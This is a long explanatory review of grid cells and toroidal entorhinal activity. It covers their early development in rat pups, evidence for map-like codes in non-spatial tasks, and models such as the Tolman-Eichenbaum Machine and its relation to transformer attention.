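Rats probably don't acquire the torus by exploring flat floors when they are young. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, recorded from rat pups and found tori in the medial entorhinal cortex by the tenth day after birth. At that age, the pups' eyes and ears are still closed, and they can't yet walk on four legs.

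A talk abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre adds that the pups were asleep and that the probes recorded up to 1,000 cells at once. Several tori were present from the start, in different parts of the region, so the division into modules seems to appear just as early. Groups of direction cells formed rings by day 9, and from day 10 the rings and tori moved in coordination.

The pups began to explore around day 15 or 16. Over the following days, the activity became aligned with landmarks, and by three weeks of age the cells had stable, periodic firing fields. This agrees with two earlier studies of single cells that *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* reviews. Neither found stable, adult-like grids before day 20. Those studies could not have detected a torus ten days earlier, because they looked for firing fields on the floor and the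 cells did not yet have any.

In *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023) raised rats for their first few months inside opaque spheres, which have no corners or straight walls. The rats still had grid cells as adults, although the cells sometimes needed a few days of experience in ordinary surroundings before they fired stably.

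A rat therefore does not have to learn the two-angle structure from navigation. It starts life with something like a blank coordinate system, and experience ties that system to particular places. The structure is literally an inductive bias, since it is there before the animal has any data about rooms.

"Innate" does not mean that genes specify every connection. A ten-day-old pup has already felt its mother and littermates, and its brain produces much spontaneous activity, which could help wire the network. Guardamagna and colleagues report that the tori appeared as inhibitory connections increased and the region's cells stopped firing in unison. That fits a model in which inhibition creates the pattern, but many parts of the cortex go through the same change at this age. The researchers studied the older, exploring pups in separate experiments, so the idea that the tori of day 10 become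 the grid modules of day 20 is a reasonable inference rather than an observation.

It is still unclear how the network gets its wiring. An earlier theory proposed that a simple sheet of neurons, without joined edges, could temporarily train the final network. Burak and Fiete found that the pattern on such a sheet tends to rotate as well as slide, and can lose its orientation within seconds when driven only by noise. The final network would then receive a jumble of different lattices.

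### Rings and simpler networks

Not every recording from the region shows a torus. Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, found that activity there can form very slow sequences while mice run on a wheel in the dark. Cells fire one after another until the sequence starts again, so the population's activity travels round a ring. This need not contradict the tori that Hermansen and colleagues found in mice on a wheel, because Hermansen's team separated the cells into groups before looking for a shape, whereas the slow sequences run through the wider population. A module's activity could move quickly over its torus while its overall level rises and falls with the slower cycle.

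The wiring among grid cells may be simpler than the torus their activity traces out. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) describes simulated grid cells that learned their patterns from position-sensitive inputs as a virtual animal explored a box. The connections among the grid cells formed a torus in one version and only a ring in another. Both versions produced aligned triangular grids. Judged by its number of components, loops and cavities, the activity was a torus in 76 of 100 simulations with the toroidal wiring and 82 of 100 with the ring. Finding a torus in the activity therefore doesn't prove that the connections have the same shape.

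In these simulations, the inputs from the explored box supply the second dimension that the ring lacks. A sleeping pup that has never explored has no such inputs to learn from. The simpler network could still explain how grids become aligned later, or in other brain regions, but it does not easily explain a torus on day 10.

Rhythms in the brain may account for part of the evidence for a torus. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi shifted the spikes in Gardner's recordings by random amounts. Shifts of less than about 100 milliseconds had little effect. With shifts of between 100 and 500 milliseconds, the torus disappeared, even though the cells' grids on the floor were almost as regular as before.

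The critical shifts are about as long as one cycle of theta or eta, two rhythms in the recordings. Eta is the slower of the two, with 3 to 5 cycles a second. di Sarra and colleagues simulated unconnected grid cells that fired at random, at rates set by the animal's position. Without rhythms, the simulated activity looked much less like a torus than the real data did, but the resemblance was close when the same rhythms modulated all the cells. A torus in an awake, foraging rat can therefore arise without an attractor network.

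The simulated cells need a position as input to determine when they fire, so they don't explain the tori in sleep. Theta can't explain how tori first appear either. In *Dynamics of ring and torus manifolds in development* (2026), a conference abstract, Guardamagna and six co-authors report that theta begins to modulate the toroidal groups of cells only at around day 14, four days after the tori appear. Slower rhythms might still play a part at day 10. Applying di Sarra's jitter test to the pups' recordings would show how precise the timing has to be at that age.

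## Does the same system map things other than physical space?

If a rat has toroidal activity before it can walk, the torus need not represent only physical space. Its two angles could in principle track any two quantities that vary smoothly, such as the pitch and loudness of a sound. The claim that place cells and grid cells can guide the design of artificial learners depends on this kind of flexibility, because most of the problems people want machines to solve don't involve moving through physical space.

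Researchers have looked for map-like activity in tasks that involve sounds, pictures and sequences of rewards. There are three ways to read what they found, and each makes a different prediction:

- A grid code for any continuous two-dimensional space. Grid cells should fire in a repeating triangular pattern across a space of sounds or shapes, and cells with neighbouring fields on the floor should have neighbouring fields there too.
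- A general code for relations. The activity should take the shape of the task, whether that is a plane, a line or a loop, and should carry over to new tasks of the same shape.
- Task relevance. Cells should respond to whatever matters for the reward at the time, and the relations among them need not carry over to anything else.

### Rats that steer a sound

In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) trained rats to move a tone through a range of pitches with a joystick. When a rat pushed the joystick down, the tone started at 2 kilohertz and rose for as long as the rat kept pushing. The rat got water if it let go between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The pitch rose at different speeds on different trials, so the rat could not succeed just by waiting a fixed time. On average, the nine rats let go in the target range on 71 per cent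 of trials.

The researchers recorded 2,208 cells in CA1 and 1,164 in the medial entorhinal cortex. The task significantly changed the firing of 40 per cent of the CA1 cells and 51 per cent of the entorhinal cells. Some fired around a particular pitch, however long the rat took to reach it, much as a place cell fires at one point on a track. But many more fired around when the rat pressed or released the joystick. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reports that only 5.5 per cent of the CA1 cells and 9.4 per cent of the entorhinal cells were tied to a particular pitch.

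The rats also searched an arena for food, which let the researchers identify place cells and grid cells. The sound task changed the firing of 25 per cent of the place cells and 34 per cent of the grid cells, compared with 35 and 47 per cent of the other cells in the same regions. The spatial cells therefore took part in the sound task but had no special role in it. Grid cells with wide fields on the floor also tended to have wide fields in the sound task, which may mean that the two tasks share a mechanism. However, a grid cell typically had no more than three fields in the sound task, too few to show whether they belonged to a repeating pattern. A better test would let rats control two qualities of a sound at once, over a range wide enough for the grid to repeat several times.

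The best evidence for task relevance comes from a control experiment in which the researchers played the same sounds to rats that were not doing the task. Only 1.7 per cent of 295 CA1 cells responded, compared with 31 per cent during the task. In two other rats, which did not control the sounds but got a reward after each one, about 20 per cent of cells responded. The task itself did not require a map of pitch, since the rats could have waited for one particular sound.

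Pitch may be partly spatial. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* (2026) raises the possibility that place cells and grid cells respond to pitch because higher sounds are naturally associated with higher points in space.

### How a brain scan might detect grid cells

Experimenters can record single neurons in people only rarely, when surgeons have implanted electrodes for medical reasons, so most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Each block contains a vast number of neurons, so a scan can't show where any one cell fires.

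A brain scan cannot show a grid directly. A block of tissue may contain grid cells of every phase, so their total activity should be about the same wherever the person is. But neighbouring grid cells share an orientation, so the total might depend on the direction of movement. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, so any effect of direction should repeat six times in a full circle. *Evidence for grid cells in a human memory network* (Doeller, Barry and Burgess, 2010) reports such a six-fold signal in people exploring a virtual arena. The signal was strongest in the right entorhinal cortex, but also appeared in parietal, temporal and prefrontal areas.

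To test for the signal, researchers first use part of the data to estimate the orientation of a person's grid, φ₀. They do this by fitting sin 6φ and cos 6φ to the scans, where φ is the direction of movement. They then check whether the signal in the remaining data rises and falls with

cos[6(φ − φ₀)]

If the grid orientation φ₀ is 10 degrees, the signal should be highest at 10, 70 and 130 degrees, lowest at 40, 100 and 160 degrees, and so on around the circle. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (2024), for example, estimated the orientation from three scanning runs and tested it on a fourth. The separate test is essential because some orientation will always fit best, even if the data are random noise. Many researchers also look for five-fold and seven-fold signals, which grid cells should not produce.

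It is still unclear how grid cells would create the six-fold signal. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three explanations:

- The preferred directions of conjunctive grid cells may line up with the axes of the grid.
- Movement along an axis activates fewer cells more often, so those cells may tire and respond less.
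- Grid cells that are close together may have similar phases, so a small block of tissue samples only part of the pattern.

The simulations favoured conjunctive cells. Bin Khalid and colleagues found too little data on individual cells to judge the effect of tiring, and no clear support for clustered phases. The size of the signal varied by orders of magnitude depending on the cells' properties and, for tiring and clustering, also on the simulated person's routes.

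A six-fold signal is therefore indirect evidence for grid cells. Cells with preferred directions 60 degrees apart could produce it without firing in a lattice, and a brain with working grid cells might produce a signal too weak to detect. The conjunctive explanation is also harder to apply outside navigation, because in a space of shapes the cells would have to be tuned to a direction of change, such as a lengthening neck, instead of a direction of movement.

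### Birds, emotions and vowels

Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens applied the method to an abstract space in 2016. Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) describe the task in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*. People saw drawings of a bird whose legs and neck could each grow or shrink. Each drawing is a point whose coordinates are leg length and neck length, and a bird that changes shape moves along a line through the space. The line's direction depends on how fast the legs change relative to the neck.

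Participants first learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second and imagined it continuing to change in the same way for four more. They then chose the symbol the bird would have reached. The fMRI signal varied with the direction of change in a six-fold pattern, in regions that overlapped with those active during spatial navigation.

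The orientation of the pattern was also consistent over time. *Grid angle consistency between separate sessions acquired within the same day* (Constantinescu, 2016) describes a test in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobe. The researchers estimated the orientation there in one session and confirmed it in another less than half an hour later. Random noise would be unlikely to give the same orientation twice, so the bird experiment is good evidence for a six-fold signal outside navigation.

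Other groups have since reported similar signals in several kinds of abstract space. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) reports one for social space, based on tests of 38 people. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) used a space of emotions with two dimensions, pleasantness and intensity. They found a six-fold signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that generalised between changing facial expressions and sequences of phrases. In *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people alter the features of an object until it matched a target. They report an entorhinal signal, as well as a three-fold signal in the hippocampus and in people's performance.

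These results favour a grid code for continuous two-dimensional spaces. However, the 2022 review *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* notes that the experiments use spaces with very few features, so it is unclear whether the code extends to less restricted thinking. Thinking about real birds, for example, involves far more than two features.

Vowels are a more natural test, because people move through a space of vowels whenever they speak. Two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract are enough to identify most vowels in many languages. Kaya and colleagues played 22 Italian speakers sounds that moved across this space in 30 directions, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They found no clear six-fold pattern. The activity seemed to reflect familiar phonetic features instead. That would fit *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* (Mok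 and Love, 2019), which suggests that grid-like patterns arise when experiences are spread fairly evenly over a space. But scalp electrodes pick up little from deep regions such as the entorhinal cortex, so the experiment could easily have missed grid cells there.

### Failures to find the six-fold signal

The largest recent failure to find a grid-like signal involved ordinary virtual navigation, where the signal should be easiest to find. In *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and scanned people while a virtual camera carried them around a room. They found no six-fold signal in either entorhinal cortex in their main sample of 110 people aged 18 to 78. On the right side of the brain, the data were about seven times more likely without a signal than with one, and on the left nearly nine times. A wider analysis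 of 207 people also found no signal, and a separate analysis of the younger participants found no significant signal.

A seven-fold signal reached statistical significance in the left entorhinal cortex, although grid cells should not produce one. The evidence for it was inconclusive in a more cautious analysis, and the signal moved to the right side when the researchers smoothed the data. This is a warning that the method can easily produce meaningless patterns.

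Two other null results are less informative. Kransberg, Sneve and colleagues (2025) did not find the signal in 64 adults (*Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*), but this was an earlier report from the same Oslo group, and the samples probably overlap. Newton and colleagues (2024), in *Entorhinal‐based path integration selectively predicts midlife risk of Alzheimer's disease*, used a more powerful scanner and the same kind of passive movement. According to Kransberg and colleagues, that study found no six-fold signal either.

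Passive movement might explain these failures. Carrying a rat around disrupts its grid cells, and Kransberg's participants had no control over their route. The scans were also short, at twenty minutes, which gave only three or four movements per run for each 10-degree range of directions. Some earlier experiments lasted more than an hour. But people don't always need to steer for the signal to appear. *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* (2023) found it while people watched someone else move. When the same people navigated for themselves, the signal was four-fold instead.

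These results suggest that the six-fold signal is real but hard to detect reliably. If researchers can miss it in 110 people moving through a virtual room, failing to find it in a space of vowels is only weak evidence against the involvement of grid cells. The positive results should also be read with caution, since researchers have found the signal in different regions and under different conditions, and null results get less attention.

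Another experiment raises doubts about what the signal does. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer* (2025), people learned an abstract map and then had to apply it after a rotation. A six-fold signal in the parietal cortex rotated too, but only after people had already transferred what they knew. At least in that region, the signal can't have made the fast transfer possible.

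### Monkeys that move through a row of pictures in their minds

Single-cell recordings avoid the problems of brain scans. In *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024) taught two monkeys the order of six pictures in a row. The monkeys used a joystick to slide the row left or right at a constant speed, so each picture was 0.65 seconds from the next. In the main task, a monkey saw only a starting picture and a target, and the row was invisible while the monkey moved it. To reach a target three pictures away, the monkey had to push the joystick in the correct direction for 1.95 seconds.

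In this task, the researchers trained the monkeys on only 15 of the 30 combinations of start and target. The monkeys did well on the other 15 from the first session. They could not have done so by memorising a separate movement for each combination, so they must have learned how the pictures were arranged.

During the invisible movement, 37 per cent of 614 entorhinal neurons in one monkey and 36 per cent of 864 in the other fired rhythmically, with peaks about 0.65 seconds apart. Nothing on the screen was changing, and the monkeys' eyes and hands showed no such rhythm. The rhythm was weaker when a monkey made a mistake. Pairs of neurons also kept similar timing relative to each other between trials, as expected in an attractor network.

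Neupane and colleagues say it is inconclusive whether this rhythm comes from grid cells. The neurons' phases were more tightly clustered than those of grid cells in rodents, and a neuron that marked each remembered picture would have the same rhythm. A row of pictures also has only one dimension, so it can't reveal a triangular pattern. The results fit a code for relations better, because near the end of a movement, firing depended more on the distance travelled than on which pictures the monkey had started from or was aiming for. However, the monkeys had previously seen the pictures side by side on a screen, so what they learned had a spatial layout, even though they had to imagine it.

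### Mice that learn loops and forks

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, tested whether mice could learn a structure that did not depend on where things were. Thirteen mice had to visit four water spots in a maze of nine locations, in the order A, B, C, D and back to A. The researchers then moved the spots, and the mice had to find the new sequence. After many such tasks, when the mice first reached D in a new layout, they took the shortest path back to A more often than expected by chance. They had not yet made that trip as part of the new task, so they seemed to know that the sequence was a loop.

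In seven of the mice, the researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex. About 74 per cent of the neurons tracked progress towards the next reward, for example by firing halfway there whether the journey was long or short. Many also preferred one stage of the loop, such as the trip from B to C. But when the layout changed, these neurons kept the same preference no more often than expected by chance.

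El-Gaby and colleagues found that this apparent disorder followed a rule. Some neurons fire at a fixed point in the loop after a particular event. For example, a neuron that fires one reward after the mouse drinks at location 1 will fire at B in a task where location 1 is A, and at D in a task where location 1 is C. When the researchers used some tasks to predict another, 39 per cent of the neurons with a preferred stage followed the rule, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The effect is modest, but the neurons' activity also predicted which places the mouse would visit later in the sequence. During sleep, neurons that shared a starting event tended to fire together if their firing points were close on the loop.

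The experiment is good evidence for a code shaped by the task. Some of the mice also showed similar activity in a loop of five rewards. But the neurons were in the frontal cortex, so the experiment does not show that grid cells or place cells have such a code.

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, followed thousands of CA1 cells in each of 11 mice over many days. The mice ran along two virtual tracks that looked the same except for a pattern on the wall near the start. The pattern indicated whether water was available at a near spot or a far one. The same grey walls appeared four times along each track.

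At first, the cells' activity was similar in places that looked alike. As the mice learned, the activity patterns for these places became almost unrelated, first for the different grey stretches of a track and later for matching stretches of the two tracks. Activity at the start and end of the tracks stayed similar in most mice. The cells had come to distinguish situations that looked identical but required different actions. Several standard artificial networks predicted the same sequences accurately without separating the patterns, so the task doesn't force every learner to separate them.

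When the researchers changed the wall patterns, activity in three mice stayed much the same everywhere except at the new patterns, as though the mice had fitted new signs into an existing map. Task relevance could explain why the cells separated the two tracks, but it doesn't easily explain this result. The mice learned the new patterns in 147 trials on average, compared with 483 for the original pair. This favours a general code for relations, although the mice had also had more practice at running, licking and watching for signs. Comparing them with equally experienced mice that had learned a track with a different structure would show how much of the gain came from the map.

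## How could such a map help a learner in a world it has not seen before?

The mice that learned new wall patterns quickly may have kept their map of the track and changed only the patterns recorded on it. Several models of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex generalize this idea by storing the structure of a world (how its positions relate) separately from its content (what is at each position). If the next world has the same structure, the learner only has to learn the new content.

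What a learner stores by plain association doesn't carry over to a new world because, as *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (2020) explains, association stores relations as links between the items themselves. Someone who has learned only that the bakery comes after the bank can't use that in a town with neither. Knowledge of family relationships carries over much better, because "daughter", "sister" and "mother" combine in the same way in every family. If we hear that Emily is Bob's daughter, we can immediately work out how she is related to everyone else in Bob's family.

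### Four rooms in a square

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) illustrates the idea with a short walk. A learner starts in a room with a cat. It goes north and finds a dog, east and finds a frog, then south and finds a pig. It has never gone west from the pig, but must predict what it will find there.

Suppose the learner has stored only what followed each combination of sight and movement. It has three entries: cat and north lead to dog, dog and east lead to frog, and frog and south lead to pig. It has no entry for pig and west, so it can only guess. A learner that knows how movements combine can keep track of its position instead:

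| Move | Position (east, north) | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | Cat |
| North | (0, 1) | Dog |
| East | (1, 1) | Frog |
| South | (1, 0) | Pig |
| West | (0, 0) | Cat, by inference |

The fourth move leads back to the starting position, so the learner can predict that it will see the cat it saw there before. The square has four passages, which the learner can take in either direction, making eight moves in all. After making three of them, it can use the same reasoning to predict what it will see after each of the other five.

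Knowing the structure of a world saves a learner more exploration the larger that world is. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a walk of 18 steps visits every place once, and a learner that knows the structure can then infer all 42 links between the places. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot inference, because the learner gets a link right without having seen it before. The learner must still have visited the place at the other end, because knowing the structure lets it work out where a move leads, but not what is in a room it has never entered.

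### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

In the table, I assumed that the learner had coordinates. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) has to learn something equivalent from experience. It is an artificial neural network named after Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied the hippocampus's role in memory for relations. It receives a stream of sensations and actions, such as "banana, north, tree, east, book", and has to predict the next sensation without being told where it is.

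The network represents three things as lists of numbers, each number being the activity of one unit:

- *x* is the current sensation, which Whittington and colleagues assign to the lateral entorhinal cortex.
- *g* is a code for position, which they assign to the medial entorhinal cortex.
- *p* is the combination of the two, which they assign to the hippocampus.

In simplified form, the network works in four steps:

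1. Move: *g*ₜ₊₁ = σ(*g*ₜ *W*ₐ)
2. Bind: *p*ₜ = flatten(*x*ₜᵀ *g*ₜ)
3. Store: *H* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢᵀ *p*ᵢ
4. Retrieve: *q* ← σ(*q* *H*)

The first line describes path integration. Each action *a* has its own table of connection strengths, *W*ₐ, which turns the code for the current position into the code for the next one. The function σ limits or reshapes the activity. The network uses the same table for "west" everywhere, so what it learns about going west in one place applies in all the others.

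The second line multiplies every number in the sensation by every number in the position code and puts the results in one long list. In the simplest version of the square, each position and each animal has its own unit. The hippocampal layer then has 16 units, one for each pairing of a position with an animal. In the first room, only the unit for "position 1 and cat" is active.

The third line adds this pattern to a memory, *H*, by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. This is Hebbian learning, and it needs only one visit. After three moves, the memory holds four pairings: position 1 with cat, 2 with dog, 3 with frog and 4 with pig.

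Now the learner goes west from the pig. The table for "west" changes the position code from 4 to 1. The network then sends the memory a query, *q*, which activates the four units that pair position 1 with cat, dog, frog and pig. Only the pairing with cat has been stored, so the memory keeps that unit active and silences the rest. Adding up the activity for each animal across all positions gives the prediction, "cat".

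In the real network, each position activates many units, and retrieval takes several rounds. Retrieval can also work in reverse. Given a cat as input, the network can retrieve the positions where it has encountered one before and use them to correct errors in its path integration.

TEM learns at two speeds. The memory *H* changes at every step and starts afresh in each new world. The tables *W*ₐ change slowly, over many worlds, by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how much each connection contributed to an error. For TEM to predict well, the tables must give different places different codes, or the memories of those places would get mixed up. They must also give the same place the same code whichever way the learner arrives, or the learner would fail to find the memory it stored there. In a family tree, "uncle" must change the code in the same way as "father" followed by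 "brother", but not in the same way as "brother" followed by "father".

### What TEM can infer

Whittington and colleagues trained the network on three kinds of structure, including rankings of four to six items and family trees of 15 or 31 people with ten kinds of relationship. After seeing items in a new order, A > B > C > D > E, the network correctly gave B as the item three places above E. In a family tree where Bob was Cat's brother and Cat was Fran's mother, it could identify Fran as Bob's niece without having seen that link.

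The third was a flat space of 61 to 127 places, where the network could move in four or six directions. The researchers put a random item at each place, so an item could not be predicted from its neighbours. Early in training, the network had to visit a place many times before it could predict what was there. After training on enough worlds, it predicted correctly on the second visit, even when it arrived by a link it had never taken. Its accuracy in a new world depended on how many of the places it had visited, not how many of the links it had used.

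These worlds had new arrangements of items, but their places were connected as before, and "north" meant the same thing. If each world counts as one example, the test worlds came from the same distribution as the training worlds. TEM can generalize across worlds of the same kind, but the experiments don't show that it can handle a kind of world it was never trained on.

After training on flat spaces, many of the position units had grid-like firing patterns. This is less surprising than it might be, since Dorrell and Whittington point out that the designers had built the modules into the network. The hippocampal units had place fields that changed location from one world to the next, because each unit needs both position and sensory input to fire.

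This suggests that when a place cell in a real brain remaps but still depends on the same grid cells, its new field should tend to fall where those grid cells fire, even if the move looks random. Whittington and colleagues tested this in existing recordings from two rooms. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the centre of the place field in each room, then correlated these values between rooms. The correlation was 0.32 across 115 pairs in rats and 0.27 across 64 pairs in mice, whereas completely random remapping would give a correlation near zero. These correlations are modest, but the model's own was also only 0.31, because each place cell can draw on several grid modules.

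TEM also matched recordings from mice that ran laps of a track and got a reward every fourth lap. Some hippocampal cells fired at the same spot on every lap, and others on only one lap in four. TEM developed both types, along with entorhinal units that tracked the lap count. Those units are still a prediction, because the mouse study did not record from the entorhinal cortex. The match in remapping is good evidence that place cells stay linked to the grid, but it can't show that an animal uses the link to infer anything about a new room.

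### How TEM relates to transformers

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. Its main operation is attention, which lets each item in a sequence draw on the others:

*y* = softmax(*q* *K*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Each earlier item has a key, stored as a row of *K*, and a value, stored as a row of *V*. The present item has a query *q*. The network scores how well the query matches each key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output *y* is the weighted average of the values, so the best-matching items count most. The number of entries in a key is *d*, which keeps the scores from becoming too large.

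In the 2021 paper, Whittington and colleagues show that TEM's memory does nearly the same thing. Putting the stored patterns into one step of retrieval gives

*q* *H* = Σᵢ (*q* · *p*ᵢ) *p*ᵢ

so each memory comes back in proportion to how well it matches the query. Every memory is a product of a position and a sensation, and the query contains only a position. After the network has added up the activity for each sensation, the expression reduces to

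retrieved *x* = α Σᵢ (*g*ₜ · *g*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

where α is a constant. The present position acts as the query, past positions as the keys and past sensations as the values. In the four-room example, the position after the fourth move matches the first stored position and none of the others, so the retrieved value is "cat".

This isn't quite attention, because it has no softmax. The derivation also uses a single retrieval step, leaves out the function σ, and assumes that training makes some extra weightings equal. The two designs are therefore closely related mathematically, but not identical.

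A larger difference is how they represent position. Attention alone does not depend on the order of the items, so a standard transformer adds a code for each item's place in the sequence, often made from sines and cosines. The fifth item gets the same code whatever came before it. Whittington and colleagues replaced this with TEM's rule, in which each action updates the code through a learned table. The fifth item in the walk round the square gets the same code as the first, because the learner is back where it started. They also computed queries and keys only from positions, and values only from sensations.

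The modified transformer learned to predict untried links after far fewer training examples than TEM, and each training step took less time. The researchers caution that the comparison was not fair, because they had not tuned TEM for speed and they stopped training at 20,000 updates, although TEM can need up to 50,000. Some of the transformer's position codes came to resemble grid cells. Because this transformer had path integration built in, we can infer little from this result about the ordinary transformers used in language models.

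### Predicting future visits

The successor representation, which could explain latent learning without distances or directions, separates places from rewards instead of structure from content. Its table of expected future visits, *M*, follows from the chances of each single step:

*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + … = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹

*T* contains the probability of moving from each place to each other place in one step. *I* counts the current visit, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight given to later visits falls.

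If a learner follows a one-way loop from A to B to C and back to A, and γ is 0.5, the row for A is about 1.14 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.29 for C. Being at A now counts as 1. Returning after three steps adds 0.5³, or 0.125, and returning again after six adds about 0.016, so the total for A approaches 1.14 as the loop continues. The learner first reaches B after one step and C after two, so their entries are a half and a quarter as large as A's.

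Multiplying *M* by the list of rewards gives the value of each place. With a reward of 10 at C, A is worth about 2.9 and B about 5.7. The successor representation works very well when the reward moves. If the reward moves to B, the same table gives A a value of 5.7 without further exploration.

The table *M* becomes inaccurate when the learner's policy (its way of choosing actions) changes. If the learner starts to travel from A to C to B, the correct row for A becomes (1.14, 0.29, 0.57). Until the learner updates the table, it will still treat C as two steps away, although C now comes next. *M* depends on both the layout of the world and the learner's habits, so a barrier or a new destination can leave parts of it out of date. The table also refers to particular places, so a learner that enters a new building has to start a new table.

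In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that the hippocampus encodes a successor representation, the matrix *M*, and that grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of *M* assigns a number to each place, and multiplying it by *M* scales all those numbers by the same factor. For an animal wandering at random in a box, many of the eigenvectors are regular waves, and some look like grids after the model sets negative values to zero.

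Dorrell and Whittington find the match poor. The model produces modules of only two cells, whereas researchers have recorded well over a hundred in one module. Many of its patterns are bands or shapeless blobs, especially in rooms that aren't square. It produces clean grids only if the animal wanders at random, but real grid cells keep their pattern under much more varied behaviour. The model also has no role for conjunctive grid cells. These problems count against this account of grid cells more than against the successor representation itself, which fitted the choices of rats and people rather well in the rearrangeable maze.

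More recent models learn the predictive map from richer inputs. Yamazaki (2026) combined spatial signals from the medial entorhinal cortex with signals about context and motivation from the lateral entorhinal cortex. The model could navigate to goals and, like real animals, developed extra place fields near objects and rewards. This makes it a better description of the hippocampus, but its map still depends on past behaviour.

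### Separate states for places that look alike

A learner that builds its map from what it sees can confuse two places that look the same. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that deals with this by giving each sight several hidden states, or "clones". Suppose a learner has seen the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. If it has a single state for C, it will also expect the sequence A, C, D, because the state contains no record of what came before. With two clones of C, one reached from A and the other from B, it can keep the sequences separate.

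The full model also includes actions. It scores a record of sights *x* and actions *a* by adding up the probability of every sequence of hidden states *z* that could have produced it:

*P*(*x*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*z*₁) Π *P*(*z*ₙ₊₁, *a*ₙ | *z*ₙ)

The sum includes only states that are clones of the recorded sights. Learning alternates between estimating which clone was active at each step and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates. The model starts with no information about distance or direction, and the actions are represented by arbitrary numbers.

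George and colleagues tested the model in a simulated room with 48 places but only four colours, so each colour appeared in many places. From a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model recovered the layout, apart from a few duplicate states. It also learned a room of the same size in which only the places near the walls looked different from the rest. In a larger empty room of 9 by 11 places, it confused a few places in the middle.

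In a harder test, the model took separate walks of 10,000 steps through two rooms that shared an area. One room also contained a second patch that looked exactly like the shared area. The model correctly joined the rooms into one map and put the second patch in the right place. The map contained routes between the rooms that no walk had followed. To plan a route, the model fixes the starting state and the goal, then works out which states and actions could connect them.

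The model separates similar-looking places, much as the hippocampus did in mice that learned two nearly identical virtual tracks. But it needs a great deal of exploration. Fifty thousand steps in a room of 48 places is about a thousand visits per place, whereas a trained TEM needs one. The comparison favors TEM, which has already learned from many other worlds what its actions do. George and colleagues also report that their graphs can transfer structural knowledge to new environments and be used to find shortcuts there, so this model doesn't always have to start from nothing either.

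### A ready-made scaffold for memories

Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus*, take the opposite approach and give the learner its structure in advance. Their model, Vector-HaSH, has several grid modules whose possible states and internal connections are fixed. The modules send random, fixed connections to a layer of hippocampal cells. The return connections form once, perhaps around birth, and then stay fixed too. Only the connections between the hippocampal cells and the senses keep changing as the model learns.

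The grid modules supply a very large number of ready-made states. Modules with periods of 3, 4 and 5 can distinguish 60 positions along a line. On a floor, they can distinguish 60 × 60, or 3,600, with only 9 + 16 + 25, or 50, grid cells. With enough hippocampal cells, each of these states is stable, so the network returns to it after a disturbance. Training the return connections on a small, continuous stretch of positions is enough to stabilise the rest, so a young animal could set up the whole scaffold by exploring a small area.

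A new memory attaches a sensation to one of these states. A blurred or partial version of the sensation later activates an approximate version of the hippocampal pattern. The grid modules then settle into the nearest valid state, which restores the exact pattern, and the network reconstructs the sensation from it. In the standard model of this kind of memory, the Hopfield network, the memories determine which states are stable. A Hopfield network of *N* neurons can hold about *N* patterns, and adding more erases even the old ones. Vector-HaSH recalls every pattern perfectly until there are as many patterns as hippocampal cells, and beyond that it gradually loses detail.

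When the model enters a new room, it starts at a random grid state and links each landmark to the state it has reached by path integration. Chandra and colleagues found that, after sparse exploration, the model could predict the landmarks along an entirely new route. After it had learned 11 rooms in succession, it could still identify its position in every room from the landmarks, although its recall of the landmarks themselves had become less sharp.

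The scaffold also helps with sequences. A conventional network has to use each pattern to reconstruct the whole next pattern, and the version the researchers tested failed within about 50 steps. Vector-HaSH only has to store which way to move on the grid, which takes two numbers. It reproduced a sequence of 14,000 grid states with 500 hippocampal cells.

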